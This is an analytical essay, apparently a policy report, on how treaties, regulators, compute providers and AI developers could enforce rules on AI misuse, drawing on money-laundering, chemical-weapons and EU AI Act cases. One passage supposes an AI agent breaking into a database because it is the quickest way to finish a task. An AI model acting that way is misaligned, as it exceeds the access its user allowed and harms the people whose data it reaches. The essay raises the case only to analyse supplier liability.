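Whatever their motives, 96% of states fully or largely meet the Task Force's standard on making money laundering a crime, according to Nershi (2024) in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*.

The banks' record is much worse. A leak from HSBC's Swiss operation showed that its bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, Nershi writes, and the Panama Papers revealed that banks and law firms around the world had routinely broken money-laundering rules. In field experiments, banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and those in wealthy countries were among the worst.

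Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that the authorities intercept, seize or confiscate between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. These estimates understate what the system achieves, because they leave out the crimes it deters and the extra trouble it causes criminals. Even so, counting statutes would greatly overstate how well the rule is enforced. In the formula for enforcement reach, *m* looks close to 1 because almost every state appears to implement the rule, but *c*, the share of forbidden transactions that banks stop, may be very low.

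Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results concern pressure on the formal financial system and do not measure whether laundering fell. Some of the missing money may have moved to money-transfer businesses or to stablecoins (digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency), neither of which would appear in their data. If so, the penalty pushed some users towards channels that regulators find harder to watch.

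The penalty also falls mainly on poorer countries. Only three places in the Global North were on the list in mid-2025, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Poorer countries may well have weaker systems on average. But if banks in rich countries are among the worst at screening customers, the list probably also reflects which countries the members can punish without much harm to themselves.

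Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the Task Force as a precedent for AI standards with real consequences. The precedent suggests that such a body can get governments to pass laws, but that it may struggle to make firms control their customers, which most rules on the misuse of AI would require.

### Help instead of punishment

Exclusion makes most sense when members are able to obey but choose not to. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the opposite presumption, that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. A state negotiates a treaty to suit its interests and can refuse to join if the result does not. Once the treaty is in force, officials follow it as a matter of routine, because weighing the advantages and disadvantages afresh at every decision would take time and resources. Governments also accept a general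 duty to keep their agreements.

On this view, lapses are often unintentional. The text may be unclear, so two governments may read the same duty differently in good faith. A government may lack the money, the expertise or the control over its own territory to do what it promised. A small state that has to outlaw private work on chemical weapons, for example, needs people to draft the law and inspectors who can recognise a suspicious laboratory. Some changes also take years, and an assessment made too early will show a breach where there is only delay. The Montreal Protocol allowed for this by giving developing countries ten extra years to meet its original limits.

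Punishment does little for any of these problems. Chayes and Chayes propose instead that treaty bodies clarify the rules, collect reports, review each state's progress and provide technical and financial help. In their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*, they added that treaties rarely authorize sanctions and that members rarely impose them even when authorized to.

Help also gives members a way to test a government's claim that it is unable to comply, the kind of excuse that Congress could not check in the 1780s. If the government still does nothing after receiving money, experts and time, it can no longer plausibly make that claim, and the other members have better grounds for excluding it.

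### Does good compliance show that help is enough?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states generally comply with regulatory treaties and that this has happened with little attention to enforcement. They rejected the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant. States decide what goes into the treaties, and if they promise only what they were going to do anyway, compliance will be high whether or not enforcement matters. The record is therefore weak evidence of how states would behave under a treaty that required more of them.

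Downs and colleagues compare treaties by their depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state usually gains by cheating while others comply. A simple inequality shows why this matters. Suppose that a state gains *g* by breaking a rule, that the other members detect a breach with probability *p*, and that they then impose a loss of *L*. A state that cares only about these amounts will comply if

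*p* × *L* ≥ *g*.

If the other members detect half of all breaches, a state that would gain 1 unit by breaking a rule needs to face a penalty of 2 units, which bad publicity might supply. If it would gain 20 units, the penalty needs to be 40. Clearer wording and better training do not reduce the penalty needed, because the state already understands the rule and can follow it. The treaty does not have to specify the penalty. Some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no formal enforcement provisions, but each side could expect the other to respond to a dramatic breach.

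Chayes and Chayes had said from the start that nobody can verify the overall level of compliance with treaties. They treated "states usually comply" and "states cheat whenever it pays" as working assumptions, and considered the first more useful. The selection problem also limits what their critics can conclude, because a record made up mostly of easy treaties cannot prove that demanding treaties need punishment any more than it can prove that help is enough.

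Treaties can also become deeper over time. In 1987 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. They set up the fund for developing countries at the same 1990 meeting, so the stricter commitment came with more help. But the limits on trade with non-members had been in the treaty from the start, so supporters of exclusion can credit those limits for the same success.

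Part of the dispute comes from using compliance to measure success. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, which requires only that conduct match a rule, from effectiveness, which requires that the rule changed the conduct. A state can comply by coincidence, and a demanding rule that many states half obey may achieve more than an easy one that all of them keep.

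Which side is right probably depends on the rule. Nearly every government already wants to stop private groups from using AI to make nerve agent, so governments would give up little by accepting a treaty duty to outlaw it. Those that fell short would mostly need expertise, and help would suit them better than threats. A limit on how capable a country's best models may become would be a much deeper commitment. If a government expected an economic or military advantage from breaking that limit, lack of expertise would not be the problem, and Downs and colleagues' argument would apply in full.

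The Financial Action Task Force's fifth round of evaluations, which started in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, is in effect a partial test of the two theories. It puts more weight than earlier rounds on how well each country's system works in practice, which demands more of states than passing a statute. If states have fallen short mainly for lack of skill and time, their results should improve with help. If they have been doing only what was easy, more of them should end up on the grey list, or the members will come under pressure to relax the standard.

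## The view that binding the supplier is enough to control the user

If the company that supplies a chatbot can make it refuse harmful requests, users cannot misuse it in those ways, so a governing body may need authority only over the supplier.

Suppliers are also far fewer than users. Only six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and a regulator with legal powers could visit their offices, demand their records and fine them, but the regulator may not even know which country a particular user lives in. A supplier can also build the rule into its product, as a manufacturer does when it fits a van with a device that keeps it below the speed limit even when no police are around. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in the 1990s that computer code can regulate people much as law does, because it determines what they can do.

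Online copying shows why regulators turn to suppliers. Large-scale piracy of music and software once took expensive equipment, so the main offenders were businesses. The internet let ordinary people do it for almost nothing. In 1997 the US Congress made it a crime to share copyrighted works wilfully, even without seeking a profit. But Zittrain (2006) recounts in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* that the law could not return copying to its earlier level without much more money for police and prosecutors. Hamilton's remedy, authority over individuals, was not enough when there were too many offenders to prosecute.

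### Kraakman's conditions

Lawyers call a third party that can block someone else's misconduct a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and asked when the law should make them liable if they fail to. An accountant, for example, can refuse to sign false accounts, and the fraud may collapse without the signature. Kraakman set four conditions for imposing such a duty:

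1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The main difficulty is that a wrongdoer refused by one supplier may find another. A dishonest company can take its accounts to a second accountant if the first turns it away, so a refusal stops the fraud only if every other accountant the company could hire would also refuse. A rule can meet this condition if it binds all the suppliers in a market, but not if it binds only the respectable ones, however carefully they follow it.

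Grokster, a company whose software let people swap music files directly with one another, lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005. Zittrain points out that its defeat had no practical effect on the use of such software. The newest file-sharing networks often had no central website or service for a court to shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software developers, and perhaps to require programs that developers could recall or modify after users had obtained them. A hosted AI model already works this way, because it runs on computers its developer controls and the developer can change it for every user at once. Hosting therefore restores the kind of control that file-sharing had removed.

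Kraakman also distinguished between the jobs a gatekeeper might do. A whistleblower reports suspected misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, while a chaperone watches and influences a client's conduct over a long relationship. Lawyers and accountants can be chaperones because they know their clients' businesses. An internet company would have found it much harder to judge whether its subscribers' messages were defamatory, because it would have needed to know whether they were true.

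### Delegation, orchestration and the governor's dilemma

A legislature can put a legal duty on accountants and punish those who ignore it, but many governing bodies have less power over the parties they depend on. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, distinguish two ways of working through an intermediary. In delegation, the governor gives an agent conditional authority to act on its behalf and can revoke it. For example, a city that hires a company to run its water supply can set the price and quality in a contract, inspect the work and end the contract if the company neglects the pipes. In orchestration, the governor has no such control. It looks for an intermediary that already shares its goals and tries to steer it with money, advice or public endorsement.

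Delegation tends to fail because the agent is capable but unwilling. Many private water companies, for example, spent too little on maintenance, and many cities eventually took the service back. With orchestration, the intermediary is more often willing but incapable. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation worked with multi-ethnic local groups that shared this aim, but people on all sides despised those groups for staying neutral.

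A governor can credibly threaten to dismiss an agent only if it has someone else to hire. Governments rarely cancel contracts with arms manufacturers that deliver late and over budget, because changing suppliers would be costly and embarrassing. The contract remains, but in practice governments have to rely on persuasion, so Abbott and colleagues regard the relationship as closer to orchestration.

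*Competence versus control* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general problem called the governor's dilemma. A governor uses an intermediary because it has expertise, credibility or practical capacity that the governor lacks. Those assets also give the intermediary leverage, since it can withhold its help or cause trouble. Tighter control limits what the intermediary can do, so the policy may fail, but the governor may lose control if it leaves the intermediary free to use its abilities. Better information would not be enough to solve this, because a governor can know exactly what a powerful intermediary is doing and still be unable to stop it.

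A governing body that relied on AI developers would face a severe form of the dilemma. It would need their expertise to know which safeguards are possible, access to their models to test them, and their records to learn what users attempt. If it orders every developer to install a particular filter, it can easily check that the filter is there, but users will look for ways around it, and developers who could design a better one have no reason to. If it instead tells developers to keep the risk low by whatever means they choose, it benefits from their knowledge but has trouble judging whether they have done enough.

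A regulator would also struggle to replace developers. It can take a model off the market, but it cannot hand the model to a more obedient company, and a ban would hurt every business that had built on the model. A fine is a more credible threat because it costs the developer money without interrupting the service. Governments can also weaken their own position by building up national champions. After 1992, EU governments helped their banks do this. The banks came to depend less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many of them lobbied to move banking supervision from national governments to the European level. A government that sponsors a domestic AI developer could lose influence over it in the same way.

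In the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, the intermediaries are also the founders. The body should have plenty of expertise, but the companies it has to control will decide how much power it has over them. Abbott and colleagues add that orchestration works badly when intermediaries would have to risk heavy losses on the governor's behalf. For example, the city-states of Renaissance Italy could not force their hired captains into battles that threatened the captains' lives and livelihoods. A voluntary body can probably persuade developers to share testing methods, but making them turn away a profitable group of customers will be much harder.

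### Compute providers and identity checks

A governing body can depend less on developers by employing its own experts or by having another intermediary check what the developers do. The companies that supply computing power are one candidate. Developers train and run the most capable AI models in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford to build. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) name nine of the most notable: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Apple, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. They propose that such companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding.

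Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would log how much compute each customer uses. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether a developer's reports to the regulator match its activity. As enforcers, they could refuse compute to a developer that lacked a required licence, or shut down a system that was behaving dangerously.

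Compute providers can help enforce some rules with information they already hold. Billing records and basic technical data probably show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute the job has used. To find out what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, the provider would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data. A provider could therefore help enforce a licence requirement for large training runs more easily than a rule about what the resulting model may do.

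Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, are the most developed proposal. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim argued that the US government should require them for customers who use large amounts of advanced compute. The government could make cloud firms report high-risk customers and refuse service to some. Egan and Heim accepted that the scheme would miss some models in malicious hands, because monitoring every model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version. Cloud firms would log all use under verified identities and deny unverified customers any compute above a legal threshold. Regulators would inspect the logs, and governments could use the system to pause the training of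 the most advanced models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents these customer checks as an extension of their success in finance. But banks have a poor record of screening customers, which is a reason to doubt that the checks would work well for compute. Cloud firms may have an easier task, because only a small number of customers can pay for the compute that a leading model requires, while a bank has to find a few criminals among millions of account holders.

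The United States began to introduce such checks under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required cloud firms to identify foreign customers and report when they trained highly capable models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not import by renting them in a third country. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls through remote access.

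The US rule on remote access to GPUs binds suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is roughly the combined power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, and data centres that already had one must obtain a licence within 90 days. US officials do not have to command the Chinese customer, but the supplier has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which a shell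 company could make difficult.

Controls on compute do much less to restrain ordinary users of a finished model. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model. A cloud firm may know that an AI company has rented 20,000 chips but know nothing about the person who asks that company's chatbot for help with a poison. Ansari notes that identity checks are harder to apply to using models than to training them, because a finished model receives vast numbers of small requests, many from other programs.

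Many compute providers are also too close to the developers to be independent checks on them. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships with large cloud firms. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use too, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Three of the nine companies they name are Chinese, so the United States could not build a complete scheme alone. Heim and colleagues accept that AI work would move to places with weaker oversight unless several countries adopted the scheme together.

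### Do hosted models meet the conditions?

Kraakman requires that penalties on the wrongdoer be inadequate, and for some misuse of AI they clearly are. A prison sentence may not deter someone who wants to kill thousands of people, and a fraudster in a country that refuses to extradite is unlikely to serve one. An employer that uses AI to reject older job applicants is easier to deter, because it has an address and assets and a regulator can fine it directly. The case for making the developer a gatekeeper is therefore strongest for misuse by people whom the authorities cannot reach or deter.

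A developer's incentives are mixed. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) observes that gatekeepers do not usually benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A developer may benefit slightly, since customers who pay per request also pay for forbidden ones. But it also wants to avoid scandals and lawsuits, so it will adopt some safeguards without being told to. A legal duty adds most where those motives are weak, for instance where nobody could trace the harm to the model.

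A badly designed duty can discourage suppliers from monitoring their users. In 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe of responsibility for a defamatory newsletter, partly because it believed CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a rival that did screen its subscribers' posts, to the stricter standard that applies to publishers. Until Congress changed the law in 1996, a service could reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. A rule that made AI developers liable only for misuse they knew about would give them the same reason to monitor less.

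A developer that hosts its model can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the account. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of finished models and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. The assessment assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has no more than moderate skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a company or agency with the resources of a state. The reliability of these controls therefore also depends on how well developers police their accounts in practice.

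Even when a developer hosts its model, wrongdoers may be able to switch to an open-weight model or a developer outside the arrangement. But the alternative has to be good enough for the task, so a rule can still work until outside models catch up.

Detection costs a developer less if it only has to block requests that nobody should make than if it has to supervise how people use the system. A filter for such requests is fairly cheap to run, but it also blocks innocent people. If 100 requests in 10 million are forbidden, a filter that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks one innocent request in a thousand will block about 10,000 innocent requests, or roughly 105 for each forbidden one it stops. That may be acceptable for a rule against making nerve agent but not for a rule against writing insulting poems.

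A chaperone would have to follow a person's activity across many conversations, which takes more work and intrudes more on privacy. Kraakman treated costs to innocent third parties as a reason against imposing a gatekeeping duty. Laidlaw goes further and criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people subject to gatekeeping mainly as sources of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights to privacy and free expression.

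### When the harm depends on the use

Even a diligent developer may not recognise misconduct when it cannot see what a customer does with the output. A request to rank 200 loan applicants looks much the same whether the bank will treat the ranking as a rough guide or reject half the applicants without reading their files. Reed and colleagues add that some risks come from how several companies' products interact. These risks may appear only once a business uses the combined system, so none of the suppliers could have warned about them.

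The usual reply is that a governing body can bind deployers separately. Reed and colleagues would keep the main responsibility on the regulated business that uses the AI, and give developers and other suppliers a share based on what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is a good answer for banks and hospitals, which regulators already supervise. But anyone who gives it accepts that binding the supplier is not enough for harms of this kind.

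A regulator without the staff to supervise every deployer could ask developers to do some of the supervision. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to write contracts allowing them to inspect third parties and to pressure or punish those that commit violations. Such a contract could let an AI developer audit a hospital's use of its model. The regulator would then need to give orders to only a few firms, but *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a poorly designed system would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". These contracts would also do little to control private individuals, since a developer cannot inspect millions of homes.

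The case for binding the supplier is stronger when the user never intended the harm. AI agents choose their own steps towards a user's goal, and Reed and colleagues warn that agents can act in ways the user neither wanted nor expected. If an agent breaks into a database because that is the quickest way to finish a task, its user has no reason to look for a developer with weaker safeguards. Kraakman's condition about market alternatives then matters much less, because the developer has to control its own model but doesn't have to stop a customer who is trying to misuse it.

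## Whether members carry out decisions they could ignore

A rule that binds suppliers has no effect until someone carries it out. For a treaty, a government has to pass a law and pay people to apply it, while a pledge depends on the firm keeping it even though nobody can force it to. In the formula for enforcement reach, *m* is the share of supply under members that implement the rule, and it is often well below 1.

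### Do treaties change what states do?

The broadest evidence is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, gives the total as 224 studies. Poirier told the magazine *Nautilus*, in an interview titled *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

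Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, as it was associated with poorer human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Child labour did fall in studies of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade treaty that preceded the WTO. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

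The review also compared four kinds of procedure that drafters can add to a treaty: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, it was the only one of the four associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they included enforcement.

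On its face this favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, whose alternative to punishment relied largely on oversight and transparency. But Chayes and Chayes also proposed money and technical help, which were not among the four features. The result for trade fits the theory of exclusion quite well, since members can withhold the benefits of trade agreements, though most governments may have wanted more trade anyway and needed little pressure.

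These findings call for caution because treaties and enforcement clauses are not assigned at random. Governments may accept a penalty clause mainly when they already intend to comply, and researchers would then attribute to the clause compliance that would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues found this selection problem in the compliance record, and it affects evidence for enforcement as much as evidence against it.

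The review's method also limits how much readers can learn about the size of an effect. To compare studies of very different things, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cut a harm by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5, and another cut it by 10 points with a standard error of 5. The first treaty would score 4 and the second only 2, even though the second had the larger effect. A high score means an effect was probably real, but it may still have been too small to matter.

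An average for a whole field can also hide an unusual success, and the Montreal Protocol is widely thought to be one. Fifty-three treaties are a tiny sample of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers chose which ones to study. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve, but they still conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. Negotiators could reasonably act on that conclusion, though it goes further than the evidence supports.

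Two smaller findings are relevant to AI. Treaties negotiated in small forums (Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five) did better than those negotiated among many countries, perhaps because large groups water down the text until everyone can accept it. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour through the contacts and public attention they bring. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change.

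### National laws against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a more direct test because it requires each member to pass laws that make its prohibitions binding on private people. The convention took effect in 1997, so members have had almost three decades to do this. According to its governing body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026), 131 of the 193 members had reported laws covering all of the basic requirements by March 2026. Another 36 had covered some of them, and 26 had either passed nothing or sent no information.

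The basic requirements, which the OPCW calls "initial measures", are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants it must declare. They include the criminal prohibitions in Article VII, legal definitions, and controls on dangerous chemicals. Compliance falls as the task becomes harder, according to the fuller figures in the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

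| Step | Members that had taken it by July 2025 (of 193) |
|---|---|
| Set up or named a National Authority | 192 |
| Sent the OPCW any information on their measures | 184 |
| Passed at least some of the basic law | 166 |
| Passed all of the basic law | 130 |
| Put the 2019 changes to the list of chemicals into effect | 82 |

Every member except Somalia had named an office to deal with the OPCW, a step a minister can take by letter. Passing the implementing law takes drafting skill and parliamentary time, and about a third of members had not finished doing so.

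The last row matters most for a body that wants to keep its rules up to date. In November 2019 the members agreed to add new chemicals, including the Novichok family of nerve agents, to the treaty's most strictly controlled list. The change bound every member from June 2020, but five years later it had taken effect in the national law of only 82. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not acted or had not reported any action to the OPCW. This record supports Hamilton's distinction between a treaty that settles everything in advance and a body that keeps issuing new decisions.

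Some of the 82 countries did not have to do anything, because countries have written the treaty's list into their law in several ways. Where a statute refers directly to the list in the treaty, an amendment can take effect automatically, but a country that has copied the list into its own statute has to change the copy. An AI treaty whose technical limits will need frequent revision could ask members to refer to its current limits in their laws. Some parliaments would object to giving up their say over later changes, and some constitutions may not allow it.

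Most of the countries without laws seem to be slow and short of staff rather than unwilling. Of the 27 with no reported law in July 2025, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft, although some drafts had been stuck for years. Governments complained of staff turnover and a lack of expertise. Several did not fully know which of their laws applied to chemical weapons, and a few reported less legislation than they had the year before. But a government that is doing nothing could give the same reasons, and only 9 of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update.

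Helping individual countries pass laws does work. In July 2025 the OPCW brought a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to its headquarters and advised them on getting a bill passed, which happened in September. This probably explains why the number of countries with complete laws rose from 130 to 131 between the two counts. The number was 107 in 2013, so it has grown by just under two a year. At that pace, it would take more than thirty years for the other 62 countries to have complete laws.

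Governments report these figures themselves, and when one does not reply, the OPCW generally repeats its previous entry. The figures also count statutes, and a country can have a complete law without any police officers who know how to apply it. Counting statutes proved a poor guide to results for money laundering.

A law against private chemists also does not stop the state itself from breaking the treaty. OPCW investigators have identified Syria's armed forces as users of chemical weapons in four reports, the latest in January 2026, and Islamic State in one. For more than eleven years the OPCW pressed Syria to correct an incomplete account of its weapons programme. Real cooperation began only after the government fell in December 2024, and even then the facts were hard to establish. In January 2026 a team went to see 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo and found them gone. Syrian officials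 first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then that they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The authorities announced an investigation. The removal may have been due to carelessness or an attempt at concealment.

The UN Security Council has more legal power than the OPCW, since it can bind every UN member and order sanctions. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011) counted at least 140 states with such laws, up from 65 in 2006. Part of that increase may reflect better reporting. The count is old and does not apply the OPCW's full list of requirements, so a close comparison with the OPCW would be misleading. Still, seven years after the resolution,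 roughly a quarter of UN members were not counted as having such laws.

If *m* were the share of members with complete laws, the figure for the chemical treaty would be 0.68. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on who is trying to break the rule. Most of the world's chemicals come from countries with large industries, so gaps in a small island state's laws affect very little ordinary trade. But a group planning an attack could look for such gaps.

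### The two levels of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses both direct enforcement and enforcement through member states, so the two can be compared within a single law. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes how the Act divides the work. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including the duties of the banks, hospitals and employers that deploy them.

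The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August and did not need the parliaments of the 27 member states to act first.

The Commission's own capacity and resolve limit how far it can enforce the rules. The AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on enforcement, and the firms it supervises can hire far more lawyers and engineers. Requesting information is an easy first step. A fine or an order that a large developer fights in court will be a better test of its enforcement.

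Progress at the national level has been much slower. By 2 August 2025 every member state had to appoint a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before sale. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists the national decisions of three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as not yet final.

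That list is a poor measure of compliance, though. Denmark had a law in force on the day of the deadline and Finland had one from January 2026, but neither was on the list in the spring. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, keeps a more complete record. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, it found that nine states had appointed both authorities. Twelve had appointed one, published a bill or announced a plan. The other six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had done none of these.

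Lack of money or expertise cannot be the main cause, because Germany, France, Sweden and the Netherlands were all among the twelve. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that still had to pass both chambers of parliament, and Poland's lower house passed one on 11 June. Neither government was defying the Commission. Each had to choose a ministry or agency for the job and then find time in parliament, which can take a long while in a federal or coalition government. Chayes and Chayes would recognise this as delay, but a company that breaks the rules in the meantime benefits just as it would from defiance.

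By contrast, all 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. They could use existing institutions for this, such as Latvia's ombudsman or Hungary's data protection authority. Similarly, almost every country has a National Authority under the chemical treaty, but far fewer have the law it is supposed to administer. A governing body that reports only the easy step of naming an institution will greatly overestimate its reach.

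The Act binds companies even where the state has done nothing, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. But in June 2026 Austria still had no market surveillance authority to receive complaints about an AI system, demand the supplier's source code or impose a fine. Marcelin notes that researchers expect the Act's mainly decentralised design to lead to uneven enforcement. Companies may also find out which national authorities are weakest and arrange their business accordingly.

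The Commission can take a member state to court for missing the deadline, but in spring 2026 it still said only that it "may" bring such a case. It has acted on a similar failure before. Agence Europe reported that it sent formal letters to 18 states that had not appointed an authority under the Data Governance Act, a data-sharing law in force since September 2023. The letter is the first stage. After the state replies, the Commission can issue a formal opinion and then go to the Court of Justice. A state that ignores the judgment may face a fine after a second case. This can take years, but the Commission can enforce the fines. When Poland refused to pay a penalty of €1 million a day in a dispute over its judges, the Commission deducted the money from EU payments to Poland. Few international bodies pay their members enough to collect fines this way.

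The Commission has also tried to rely less on the states. In November 2025 it proposed that the AI Office should supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose supplier also made the underlying model. Under this proposal, a chatbot from a company that trains its own models would come under the Office, while a bank's loan-scoring tool built on another firm's model would stay with a national authority. The Act as amended in July 2026 gives the Office responsibility for certain systems as well as models. Central enforcement removes the risk that a state will fail to act on the biggest developers' products, but it does much less to address that risk for the many thousands of organisations that deploy them.

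### The Joint Commitment

A pledge such as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities has neither the Commission's fines nor a national law behind it. The six companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026, with no stated penalty. By early December several of them had also made the Dumfries House pledges, but this does not show that any of them had kept the Joint Commitment. It would be unfair to read much into the absence of results by then, because two months is a short time to set up a board committee or arrange an outside assessment.

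There is a case for such pledges, since the alternative in the United States was probably no common rule at all. Six firms can agree more quickly than a hundred governments, and the treaty review gives some reason to think that small groups and the publicity of signing both help. A board committee that must review progress gives someone inside the company a reason to ask awkward questions. A public promise may also have legal consequences that its text does not mention. US consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a firm that advertised a safeguard it did not have could be sued.

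However, the companies helped decide what they would promise, so Downs and colleagues' objection applies, and high compliance in a year's time may reveal little about the pledge. The company's own committee would also be reviewing the company's conduct. Another danger is that signing earns political credit and reduces the pressure on legislators, which would resemble the behaviour that Poirier and Hoffman suspect in repressive governments.

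Developers will probably keep the pledge most reliably where breaking it would hurt them anyway. They already have reason to pay for security, for example, because none of them wants its best model stolen. A commitment to hold back a finished product is probably less reliable, because the company would lose sales while a competitor sold a similar one. The treaty review's most hopeful result for pledges is the effect of signing, but this gives no reason to expect a company to take a large loss to keep a promise it made two years earlier.

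### How default spreads

A company willing to keep a promise if its rivals do may drop it once one of them stops, much as Hamilton expected of the American states. How far noncompliance spreads depends on how many members comply only if others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this kind of process in the 1970s, using riots as an example, and the same reasoning applies to treaties and consortia.

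An arrangement might have ten members, numbered 0 to 9. Each member's number is its threshold, the smallest number of other members that must comply before it will comply too. Member 0 complies whatever the others do, Member 1 complies if at least one other does, and so on up to Member 9, which complies only if all nine others do. If all ten comply, every threshold is met, and an observer would see perfect compliance.

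Now suppose that Member 0 stops complying, perhaps because a new government takes office. This single defection ends all compliance. Each of the nine remaining members sees only eight others complying, which is not enough for Member 9, so it stops. Each of the remaining eight then sees only seven others, which is not enough for Member 8. This continues down the list until only Member 1 is left, and it stops too because nobody else is complying.

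The outcome is very different if no threshold exceeds five, so that Members 6 to 9 each comply as long as five others do. When Member 0 defects, each of the other nine still sees eight members complying, so they all keep complying. This arrangement can survive any four defections, because the six remaining members would each see five others complying. A fifth defection could lead the rest to defect. The rule and the penalties are the same in both cases, and the two arrangements look alike until the first defection.

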